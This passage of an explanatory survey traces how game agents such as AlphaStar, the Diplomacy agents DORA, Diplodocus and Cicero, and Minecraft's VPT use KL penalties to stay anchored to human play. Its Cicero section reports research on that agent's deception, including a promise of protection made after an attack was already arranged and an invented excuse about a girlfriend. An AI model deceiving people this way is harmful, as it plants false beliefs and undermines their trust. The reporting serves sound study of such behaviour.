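In *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that AlphaStar relied too heavily on human data, which made it more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. They built a small version of AlphaStar but did not use it to test this claim. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), a student-scale project, offers slight support. It compared three ways of stabilizing RL in StarCraft II, two of which used a KL penalty. The agent trained without the penalty developed the most unusual strategy, "presumably" because nothing penalized it for doing so.

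Agents with the penalty still found new strategies. StarCraft Commander, which had a KL penalty, used large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground, to beat a professional. People had seldom played this way, but some adopted it afterwards. Diego Schwimer, another professional, called AlphaStar's gameplay "unimaginably unusual". The penalty probably makes some discoveries less likely, but in StarCraft an agent without it may not get good enough to make them.

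Developers can also relax the penalty as training proceeds. *Faynt* (2026) describes agents for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee that learned from human games and then by self-play, with a penalty similar to AlphaStar's. The first RL runs gave the penalty a weight of 0.1. A later run, continuing from one of these, cut the weight to 0.003 and added a second KL term with the two arguments swapped, also weighted at 0.003. By then the agent could play well, so it presumably needed less guidance toward strategies worth trying.

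AlphaStar kept some human habits that its reward did not require. Its interface let it select groups of units more flexibly than people can, but Vinyals and colleagues found that it did not seem to take advantage of this, which they attributed to its human training data. An earlier version, which beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018, averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for one of its opponents, Grzegorz Komincz. DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* attributes the low rate partly to learning from replays. Komincz said the agent had "a very human style of gameplay".

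These are impressions and side effects, since DeepMind's aim was to win. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), which introduced piKL, contrasts its method with AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's penalty helped the agent explore during training, whereas piKL uses a KL penalty when choosing each move, to play more like a person.

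## Planning held close to human play: piKL and Diplodocus

AlphaStar only had to beat its opponent, but Diplomacy players also need help from some of the people they are trying to beat. An agent can therefore fail because the other players don't understand what it is doing. To address this, researchers at Meta applied the KL penalty to the agent's planning and to its expectations about other players. They kept the penalty in place throughout self-play, so the resulting agent, Diplodocus, stayed anchored to human play rather than only starting from it.

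### Diplomacy without messages

Seven players each control a European power of the early 20th century and compete for 34 supply centers on a map of 75 provinces. Each begins with three or four units and the same number of centers, and a player who controls 18 centers wins. On each turn, all players secretly write an order for each of their units. A unit can hold its position, move, support another unit, or help carry an army across water. All orders then take effect at once. Units are equally strong, so capturing a defended province usually takes support from a second unit, which may belong to another player.

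In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, but they can still communicate through their orders (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, *No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). For example, a player can propose an alliance by supporting someone's unit, or declare war by massing units on a border.

If nobody reaches 18 centers, researchers usually divide the score in proportion to the square of each player's number of centers. Four survivors with 12, 10, 6 and 6 centers would get 46%, 32%, 11% and 11%. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%, which is the benchmark for all the Diplomacy scores below.

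### Conventions that no human shares

In a game like Go, self-play can approach a policy that holds up against any opponent. That guarantee disappears when success depends on cooperation. Suppose two allies in Diplomacy each have a unit next to an enemy province. Either unit could attack while the other supports it, but a support order only works if it matches the move exactly. If both attack, or both support, the plan fails. Copies of one agent can settle on either arrangement and follow it perfectly, but they will fail every time with a partner who is used to the other one.

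*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens in practice. Its agent, DORA, learned without human games. One network proposed plausible actions (complete sets of orders for a player's units), and another estimated the players' scores from a position. On every turn of self-play, a planning procedure looked one turn ahead for an approximate equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player would gain by changing alone. Because a player can have more than 10²⁰ possible actions, the procedure also tried local changes to the proposed orders to find good ones the network had not proposed. Both networks then learned from the results.

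In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 78% against leading human players, including the top-ranked one, after a correction for luck. The seven-player results were very different. In the table, SearchBot is an earlier agent that plans with networks trained on human games.

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
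| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The first two rows could partly reflect the advantage that six identical players have over an outsider. The last two rows are harder to explain that way, because the two agents were trained by the same method with different random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. They had apparently learned different conventions, and little in their training favored the human ones.

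### Starting from human games isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to start self-play from a policy that already follows the human conventions. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) describes earlier work by Lerer and Peysakhovich on a related idea, adding human examples to self-play. This increases the number of starting points from which training reaches an existing convention, and starting from a model trained on those examples should make that outcome even more likely. It remains unclear how long an agent will keep following the convention if training no longer uses the examples.

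Paquette and colleagues had already seen an imitation policy lose some of its ability to cooperate after RL. They trained a network, DipNet, on human games and then trained a copy further with RL in self-play. In games among copies of the imitation policy, 7.4% of support orders went to another player's unit, and 10.2% of those were decisive, meaning that they made the difference between success and failure. After RL, the share of support orders that went to another player rose to 9.1%, but only 5.3% of those were decisive. Decisive help to another player therefore fell by about a third as a share of all support orders. The RL policy still won 14.0% of games against six copies of the imitation policy, while the imitation policy won 6.2% against six copies of the RL policy.

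The DORA paper includes the same kind of test with a much stronger method. DNVI, short for deep Nash value iteration, trained much as DORA did, but started with networks trained on human games. In one variant, DNVI-NPU, a frozen network trained on human games proposed the actions throughout training, so self-play could choose only among moves that people were likely to consider. After 50,000 training updates, the variant scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than twice an equal share. After 300,000 updates, it scored 28.4%. Its score against six copies of DipNet fell from 45.6% to 35.9% over the same period. Even with its moves restricted, further training made the variant weaker against these human-like opponents.

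The reward in these games is the real score, so the agents weren't exploiting a faulty measure of success. The problem was that they earned it by playing with copies of themselves. During self-play, an agent's partners change along with it, so a new habit doesn't lower the score if all the copies adopt it together.

### The piKL-hedge procedure

piKL-hedge, the planning method from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, adds a KL penalty to an older algorithm, hedge. Hedge chooses a policy by playing many imaginary rounds of the current turn:

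1. A network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. Each player draws one action at random from its current policy.
3. For each action a that a player could have chosen, the procedure estimates what it would have earned against the actions the others just drew. A value network supplies the estimate by judging the position that would follow. Q(a) is the average of these estimates over all rounds so far.
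4. Each player adopts a new policy, π(a) ∝ exp( Q(a)/κ ), and the procedure returns to step 2.

The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The temperature κ controls how sharply a player favors the actions that have done best. It starts high and shrinks over the rounds, which limits the influence of early luck. Hedge is one of a family of algorithms that minimize regret, the extra reward a player would have earned by playing the best fixed action in every round. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies approach an equilibrium as their average regret approaches zero, but the guarantee is weaker with seven players.

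piKL-hedge changes what each player wants. If τ is the imitation policy (p in the earlier formulas), player i now maximizes

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where uᵢ is the expected reward and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies. The new version of step 4 follows in two lines. Ordinary hedge picks the policy that maximizes average reward plus κ times the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is larger the more random the policy is. Subtract the penalty from that and collect the terms:

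Σ π(a) · [ Q(a) + λ log τ(a) ] − (κ + λ) · Σ π(a) log π(a).

Maximizing this in the same way as the earlier penalized objective gives

π(a) ∝ exp[ ( Q(a) + λ log τ(a) ) / (κ + λ) ].

With λ at zero, this is hedge again. With a very large λ, it is the imitation policy. And as κ goes to zero, the exponent becomes Q(a)/λ + log τ(a), so

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a)/λ ).

This is the closed form derived earlier, which is also the optimum in RLHF. A reward model gives an answer the same score however the policy changes, but in Diplomacy Q(a) depends on what the six other players do, and they are adjusting their own policies by the same rule. The procedure therefore needs a loop to find seven policies that each satisfy the formula given the other six.

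For example, suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the rarer action would raise the player's expected score by 0.05, or five percentage points. With κ near zero, the player chooses the rarer action 15% of the time at λ = 0.1, 94% at λ = 0.01, and practically always at λ = 0.001.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay* measured human-likeness on 226 games kept out of training, and strength in games against six copies of the imitation policy. At λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge predicted people's orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as high. With a lighter penalty, λ = 0.001, it beat planning without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction. Similar planning also improved both strength and the prediction of human moves in chess and Go. For comparison, DORA's most likely order matched the human's only 29.1% of the time, and DNVI-NPU's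 matched it 37.8% of the time.

### Modeling many kinds of player

Real players differ in how much they rely on habit, and the same person may play one turn on instinct and think hard about the next. A single λ can't represent this variation, so *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a range. In this version, called DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"), each player draws a λ at random in every imaginary round and follows the policy for that weight.

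During matches, the agent assumed that each player's λ was equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. In the example with the rarer but better action, the imitation policy predicts that a player will choose that action 10% of the time. The agent would expect about 77%, which still leaves a sizable chance that the player follows habit.

The agent then chose its own move with λ = 0.0001, the lowest weight in the range. At that weight, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point in expected score multiplies an action's odds by about 22,000, so the penalty hardly restrained the agent's own choice and mainly affected its predictions of the other players' moves. This makes sense for a player who wants to win, since the others don't know that it is less bound by habit than they are. On the first turn, however, the agent used λ = 0.01 to vary its openings and make them look more human.

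### A fixed anchor inside self-play

Diplodocus came from putting this procedure inside DORA's training loop. Its imitation policy learned from about 46,000 games on the website webDiplomacy, using only the moves of players in the top half of the ratings. A copy of this policy initialized the network that proposes actions, which then kept learning. The original stayed frozen as the anchor τ for every search in every training game.

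On each turn of self-play, the proposal network generated candidate actions and DiL-piKL searched over them for 256 rounds. The value network learned to predict the resulting scores. The proposal network learned to reproduce the search's policy for a randomly chosen λ, so it kept proposing typical human moves alongside better ones. DORA's search for overlooked orders proved unnecessary because the human anchor already supplied enough variety.

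The researchers trained two versions. In Diplodocus-Low, players had a λ of either 0.0001 or 0.1 during training, and in Diplodocus-High, either 0.01 or 0.1. The names refer to the lower λ in each pair. Both versions used the same settings in matches.

The penalty mattered more during training than during play. When Bakhtin and colleagues added DiL-piKL to networks trained only on human games, it gave little or no advantage over ordinary hedge. It raised the score substantially when added to networks that had learned through self-play with the same penalty. A value network trained only on recorded games estimates a position's value from how those games tended to end, while the self-play version also learned what positions are worth when competent, human-like players continue from them.

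A network can also learn to copy the output of such a search, as *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) showed with a language model. Xu and colleagues generated games with DipNet, used piKL-hedge with DipNet as the anchor to value the actions, and trained the language model toward the resulting policy, one unit's order at a time. Playing without search, the model scored 23.0% in a mixed group of agents. Cicero, a Diplomacy agent from Meta that also negotiates in English, scored 20.8%, also without search. Xu and colleagues estimate that they used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, though they inferred Cicero's figure from the number of processors it used. Splitting the action into single orders was essential. A version that had to write all its orders at once scored 0.8% against six DipNets even after training, compared with 29.4% for the full method.

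### Results against agents and people

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested Diplodocus in games whose players were drawn at random from a fixed group of agents. They retrained the older methods with the same network design so that better networks would not explain differences in the results. BRBot, in the third row below, was trained to do as well as possible against the imitation policy.

| Agent | Use of human play in training | Score in the group | Score against people | Elo rank among people |
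|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Start and fixed anchor | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| Diplodocus-High | Start and fixed anchor | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| BRBot | All opponents are the imitation policy | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI-NPU | Start, plus frozen proposals | 20% | – | – |
| DNVI | Start only | 15% | – | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The scores in the group have a standard error of one percentage point, so Diplodocus's lead is clear. But the group may have favored Diplodocus, because five of the eight agents also used DiL-piKL and so behaved much as Diplodocus predicted its opponents would.

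The tournament against people avoids that problem. It had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game pitted one agent against six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Four agents played 50 games each. The organizers paid participants by the hour instead of by result, to discourage collusion. The ranks in the table cover the 43 participants, agents included, who played at least five games. The Elo ratings adjust for opponents' strength and the advantages of different starting countries.

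Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are large. Diplodocus-High's 27% and BRBot's 23% each have a standard error of four points, so the tournament alone doesn't show which is stronger, and it doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The evidence that Diplodocus-High is stronger than DORA is much better, because the gap of 14 points between them is nearly three times its standard error. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified. Even so, DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, which suggests that an agent that had never seen a human game could match an average field. But the skills that had decisively beaten leading players in the two-player version gave it no advantage here.

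Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent had played in which. All three picked one of the two Diplodocus versions as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and one considered Diplodocus-Low "very weak" while another called it "exceptional". They found DORA's faults more obvious. One expert wrote that it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. Another said it did not account for "vindictiveness", the human tendency to retaliate even when another move would be better.

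### Drift with and without the penalty

Bakhtin and colleagues made the clearest comparison between starting from human play and staying anchored to it by testing agents at intervals during training. They measured each agent's score against six copies of HedgeBot, which runs ordinary hedge on networks trained on human play. They also measured how often the most likely order under the agent's learned policy matched the human player's, in about 630 games that the imitation policy had not trained on. All agents used the same search settings in the test games, so the differences came from training.

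DNVI started out predicting people as well as the imitation policy did, but it moved away from human play during training. DORA, which had no human data, also ended up far from human play. Diplodocus-High greatly improved its score while still predicting human orders accurately, and it finished well ahead of DNVI and DORA on both measures. DNVI and Diplodocus started from human-trained networks of the same design but used different planning methods in the training games. Diplodocus's method included a penalty that stayed in place throughout training. DNVI's planner also used a different rule for minimizing regret, but this is unlikely to explain the result, since both rules predicted people poorly without a penalty in the earlier piKL experiments.

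In AlphaStar's tests, a standing penalty had also worked better than a human starting point alone, but there the benefit was in exploration. In Diplomacy the penalty also affects which conventions can survive. Suppose two players each choose arrangement X or Y, and both gain 0.05 in score if their choices match. People choose X 80% of the time. With no penalty, always choosing X and always choosing Y are both equilibria and earn the same reward, so the players have no reason to prefer the human convention. If both players have λ = 0.1 and κ is near zero, the only equilibrium is for each to choose X about 85% of the time.

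At λ = 0.01 the penalty is too weak to do this. Two players who have drifted to Y can stay there, choosing it about 96% of the time. But a mixture of weights can preserve the human convention. If each player is equally likely to have λ of 0.1 or 0.01, as in the training of Diplodocus-High, the equilibrium at Y disappears again and the players choose X about 93% of the time overall. The players with the heavier weight choose X often enough that those with the lighter weight do best by choosing it too.

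### Why a best response to a human copy overfits

BRBot took what might seem a simpler approach to doing well among people and trained directly against a copy of them. In each training game, one player maximized its score with no penalty while the other six followed the imitation policy. These opponents never changed, so they couldn't drift into private conventions.

But they also made the imitation policy's mistakes, and an agent that practices against them learns to rely on errors that real players seldom make. Suppose an attack gains 0.20 in score if a neighbor leaves a province undefended and loses 0.10 otherwise. If the imitation policy leaves it undefended 40% of the time, the attack gains 0.02 on average, and BRBot will learn to make it. Against people who leave it undefended only 10% of the time, the same attack loses 0.07 on average.

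The errors also distort the agent's judgment of positions. Diplomacy players can sometimes form a stalemate line, a defense that holds indefinitely if every order is right. An imitation policy is likely to make a mistake eventually, so an agent trained against it will undervalue such a line when defending and expect to break through when attacking. In DiL-piKL, the modeled opponents look ahead and avoid the worst blunders while still playing like humans. Bakhtin and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for Diplodocus's success.

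The experts' comments are consistent with this account. One noted that BRBot often supported other players' moves in ways that made no sense, and sometimes even invited them to take its own centers. This may have worked against the imitation policy, though nobody tested that. BRBot still scored 23% against people, well above an equal share, so much of what it learned from playing the imitation policy did carry over. A language model trained against a reward model can develop a similar weakness. BRBot trained on the game's real score, but its opponents were a learned approximation of people, and optimizing against them without limit also rewarded it for exploiting whatever the approximation got wrong.

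## Cicero: optimized moves, imitated language

Diplodocus played Diplomacy without messages. In the standard game, players negotiate privately in pairs before writing their orders, and their agreements are not binding. Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, played this version with people in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero's two main parts. A planner shaped by RL chose the moves, and a language model trained only to imitate people wrote messages about them.

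### From plan to message

The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Meta pretrained it on internet text, then trained it on 40,408 webDiplomacy games containing 12.9 million messages. The model learned to predict each message from the conversations so far, the board, recent orders and the writer's rating. During matches the researchers set the rating to the top fifth of players, much as Maddison and colleagues had chosen which rank of Go player to imitate.

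A model trained this way can write plausible messages that are unrelated to the agent's next moves. The researchers therefore gave it another input, the intent, which lists planned orders for the sender and the recipient. If the intent includes Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write a message asking for that support.

The human records contain no intents, so the researchers had to infer them. A player's actual orders make a poor label, since the player may have lied or changed plans after sending the message. Instead, they trained another model to predict orders from conversation, leaving out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. They scored each turn by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be afterwards. The model then labeled each message with the orders it predicted would follow if the conversation ended there in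 agreement. On a small test set, the labels included the orders mentioned in the message 97% of the time. A false promise of support would therefore tend to get the label "support", so the language model could learn to match messages to plans even when a player's actual orders differed from the message.

Two expert players, both co-authors, rated messages for 126 situations without knowing which version had written them:

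| Input to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Many messages were still unusable. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones, together rejected about 53% of candidates in the games against people. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In sensitive situations, a third filter compared eight candidates by predicting how the recipient would respond to each. It dropped the three with the lowest expected scores for Cicero, and Cicero picked at random from the rest.

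### Planning around a conversation

The planner used piKL, with an anchor that now depended on the messages as well as the board. A policy trained only by imitation was easy to manipulate. In one position, the imitation policy gave a 94% chance that England would move an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing, and the policy put the chance of a move to Belgium at 85%. In human games, players seldom send such thanks without a real agreement, so the policy had learned to treat the message as proof of one. The planner corrected this by also considering which moves would benefit England.

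Because conversations are private, Cicero ran piKL separately with each other player and combined the six predictions. It chose the order set that did best against those predictions, with a small penalty (λ = 0.003) for moves that were unlikely given what it had said. It updated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and took its next intent from the new plan.

The researchers trained the network that evaluated positions through self-play with a fixed human anchor, as in Diplodocus. These training games had no messages, because simulating conversations would have taken a huge amount of computation. Instead, the researchers used an anchor that predicted all seven players' orders jointly. If one player's attack often came with a neighbor's support in the human records, the anchor made the two orders likely to occur together. This preserved some of the effects of conversation, even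 though the anchor's input included no messages. Against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders, an agent using this value network scored 55%, compared with 47% for an agent whose value network was trained by the Diplodocus method.

### Why RL left the language alone

In Cicero, game results trained only the networks behind the planner, whereas the reward in RLHF trains the model that writes the text. The planner influenced the messages by choosing their intents, and the third filter let expected score directly influence the wording a little. By dropping three of eight random candidates, this filter can make a given message at most 1.6 times as likely, which keeps the KL divergence from this step below 0.5 nats.

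Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents trained through self-play did well at their task but developed language that people could not interpret. As with DORA's private conventions, a code that only an agent's copies understand earns as much reward as plain English would. RLHF is less prone to this problem because its reward comes from a model of human judgments, not from a partner that is learning the same code.

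The argument is strongest against self-play with no human anchor. Meta did not report trying RL on the messages with a KL penalty, so Cicero doesn't show that that approach would have failed. Later researchers put language and strategy in one model. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any general language model negotiate, keep a diary and write its own orders. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses RL to train a language model to negotiate, with no separate strategy module.

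### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five.

The opponents did not know that an AI was in their games, and none of their messages during play suggested that they had noticed. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the fast pace helped hide Cicero's mistakes. Meta AI went further in its announcement, *CICERO* (2022), crediting the agent's skill with language and writing that players often preferred working with it to working with other people.

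The league results can't show how much of the score came from talking. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested altered versions of Cicero in simulated games, with 280 games per pairing:

| One player | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| With a value network trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
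| Sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

What Cicero wrote hardly mattered in those games, even though the first column makes conversation look decisive. Without intents or any filtering, it scored slightly higher, at 35.5%. The imitation agents had learned from human games that frequent friendly messages go with friendly behavior, so an opponent could win them over by talking a lot. BRBot had probably learned to exploit an imitation of human players in a similar way.

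Copies of Cicero were much harder to persuade. Against them, Cicero scored about six points lower without its RL-trained value network and about four points lower without any conversation.

### The 2024 reassessment

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested communication more directly in 180 games, each played by seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could communicate. Those three either wrote freely, exchanged only the parts of messages that concerned moves, or sent random messages taken from old human games.

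The best setting, in which messages were only about moves, added 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, so the data are consistent with no benefit from meaningful messages. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 supply centers, about 14 times as much. However, this experiment measures how well Cicero can influence other Ciceros, whose planners discount messages that conflict with their interests, and people may respond differently.

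The same researchers ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20. Since it held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 if every player had been equally good, so the number of wins exaggerates its lead. The average number of supply centers is better evidence. Cicero averaged more centers than the human players did with each of the seven countries. The gap was widest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and narrowest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

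This time the players knew they would face an AI, and they guessed which opponents were Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people could identify it reliably. The players' average F-score, which combines how many bots they caught with how often their accusations were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end. But each game had so many Ciceros that labeling every opponent a bot would also score about 0.8, assuming the score treats Cicero as the class to detect. The players' behavior is more persuasive evidence, since they reported lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of those to other people.

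Cicero was also less persuasive than human players. The researchers recorded the moves players planned before talking and checked whether they later adopted a move that someone had suggested. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%.

Conversation helped Cicero coordinate. In the 2022 league games, the orders it planned before any talk on a turn would have included or received 2.1 support orders per game that matched a move actually played. After talking, the number rose to 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the human players.

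Most of Cicero's advantage therefore seems to have come from choosing moves well. RL had improved its move selection beyond its human examples, while its message writing, trained only by imitation, was worse than people's at persuading. Imitation may not be the only reason, because the planner considered only how messages affected the current turn, not how they might change a relationship over a whole game. Neither study had a silent Cicero play against people, who might refuse to work with a player who never answers.

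### Honest intents and broken promises

Meta designed Cicero to write messages describing the moves it planned at the time of writing. Mike Lewis, a co-author of the Cicero paper, said it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" (quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*). In a December 2022 Reddit discussion, the team wrote as MetaAI_Official that Cicero did not lie to mislead opponents, but sometimes changed its plan after making an agreement.

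In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to defend it if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan can't explain this, because Cicero made the promise after arranging the attack.

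The design allowed both kinds of behavior. An intent lists orders, so it can't fully represent a conditional promise of protection. The expected-score filter was meant to stop Cicero from revealing its plans to an enemy, so it favored messages that hid an attack.

Cicero also had little incentive to keep a promise once a better move appeared. With λ at 0.003, a gain of one percentage point in expected score was enough to favor the new move unless the anchor policy rated the promised move at least 28 times as likely as the new one. The value network didn't take messages as input either, so its estimates couldn't account for the trust Cicero would lose in later turns by breaking a promise.

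Another of Park and colleagues' examples is a false statement that probably came from copying people, not from the game's reward. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because such remarks were common in the human messages. They blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

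These examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the moves players promised with the orders they gave, and flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Only about half of the flags were correct, and the method couldn't detect betrayals of a general alliance, so the true rates could differ considerably.

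The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and 7.1% of other people's. But they were poor judges, catching only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another. So Cicero probably broke promises about specific moves less often than people did. That is compatible with Meta's denial that Cicero lied on purpose, but the North Sea case shows that tying messages to planned moves was not enough to make the agent honest.

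## Minecraft: a broad imitation model, then reward

Minecraft has no fixed goal, whereas records of Go, StarCraft II and Diplomacy games show people trying to win. Minecraft players explore a randomly generated world made of blocks, where they may build houses, hunt animals, fight monsters or dig for diamonds. A policy that imitates them learns many activities, most of them irrelevant to any one task. A language model similarly learns from text that people wrote for many purposes. This makes two Minecraft agents, OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) and Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, the closest of the game cases to language models.

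### Video PreTraining

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) started with about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, which shows what players saw but not which keys they pressed. They trained a network on about 2,000 hours of contractors' recorded play to infer the key presses and mouse movements, used that network to label the web videos, and trained a policy to imitate the actions in the labeled videos.

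This broad model was a weak player. In an hour it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches that players need for most tools, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. The researchers therefore trained it further on videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". The resulting "early-game" model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but showed no new skills.

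The task for RL was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. Experienced players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. They have to cut wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a better pickaxe and a furnace, smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and use that to mine three diamonds.

If only the diamond pickaxe earned a reward, an agent would almost never receive one, so Baker and colleagues also rewarded every item on the way to it. Collecting the full quantity of an item was worth 1 point for wood and stone items, 2 for coal and torches, and 4 for iron items. Three diamonds were worth 8 points, as was a diamond pickaxe.

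Rewards were still far apart. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. The reward could also mislead the agent. The fastest way to earn points for stone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but an agent that does this leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe.

Baker and colleagues added a KL penalty toward the frozen pretrained policy and cited AlphaStar for it, so the resemblance between the two agents does reflect influence here. The penalty, KL(p ‖ π), puts the pretrained policy first, which heavily penalizes the agent for dropping actions that people use. In their experience, a high weight kept the agent from optimizing the reward, and a low one failed to protect its skills. They therefore started the weight, λ, at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each training iteration, which reduced it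 to about 0.027 after about 4,000 iterations.

### Where training started

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Final reward | Items obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Near 0 | Occasional sticks |
| Broad model | Yes | About 13 | Up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Up to diamond pickaxes |
| Early-game model | No | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

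The agent with random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. Even a player already facing a tree must choose the attack action 60 times in a row to cut one log. An agent that attacks at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

The agent that started from the broad model earned most of the early rewards but did not learn to smelt iron, probably because the broad model was too unlikely to do so even when it had the materials. The agent that started from the early-game model got past this point. Its training had the same three stages as a typical chatbot's.

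After RL, the agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for human players with the same goal and time limit were 57%, 15% and 12%. The agent was at least as good as people at finding diamonds, but it turned them into a pickaxe much less often.

Another version, trained further on recordings of contractors building houses, made 213 times as many crafting tables as the broad model and could also make stone tools, yet it was not the best starting point for reinforcement learning. In a preliminary comparison, it earned more reward than the early-game model at first, but the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 games and showed signs of smelting iron. The final difference in reward was small. The house-builders worked mainly with wood, sand and dirt, so their recordings may have contained little that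 would help with iron. In AlphaGo, too, the stronger policy had guided search less well than the weaker one.

Human data is not always necessary in Minecraft. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, an agent that started from scratch and found diamonds in every training run, within 100 million steps. But Dreamer 3 had an easier interface than VPT. It could craft an item with a single action and received its inventory as data, whereas VPT had to drag items around menus with a mouse. The value of imitation therefore depends partly on how many precise actions an agent must take before its first reward.

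### Skills that don't earn a reward yet

The agent without a penalty learned only the four items that the early-game model could already obtain. Its progress stopped after about 100,000 of roughly 1.3 million games. Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. The agent probably lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe while RL was improving its wood-cutting, before it had earned any reward for making one.

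The penalized objective explains why a KL penalty should help. Suppose the agent reaches a furnace but has not yet learned that smelting leads to reward. Every action then has the same expected reward, and the penalty keeps the odds between equally rewarded actions as they were after imitation. The best policy is therefore the imitated human policy, p, for any λ above zero and either order of the KL divergence. Without a penalty, every policy is equally good there, so nothing corrects the agent if training it to cut wood also changes what it does at a furnace. Once the agent starts to receive rewards for smelting, r(a) differs between actions and the policy can move away from p.

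RL developers often encourage exploration with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. When all actions earn equal reward, the bonus favors choosing them equally often, and an agent that does this almost never cuts down a tree. VPT replaced the bonus with its penalty so that an agent with no evidence about what to do next would act like a person rather than at random.

The comparison in the table is imperfect because the agent without a penalty used a lower learning rate and the researchers ran each version only once. At the normal rate, that agent didn't even learn to collect logs, so the researchers tried five rates and reported the best, about one-seventh of the normal one. The penalty may therefore have helped partly by preventing large, damaging updates.

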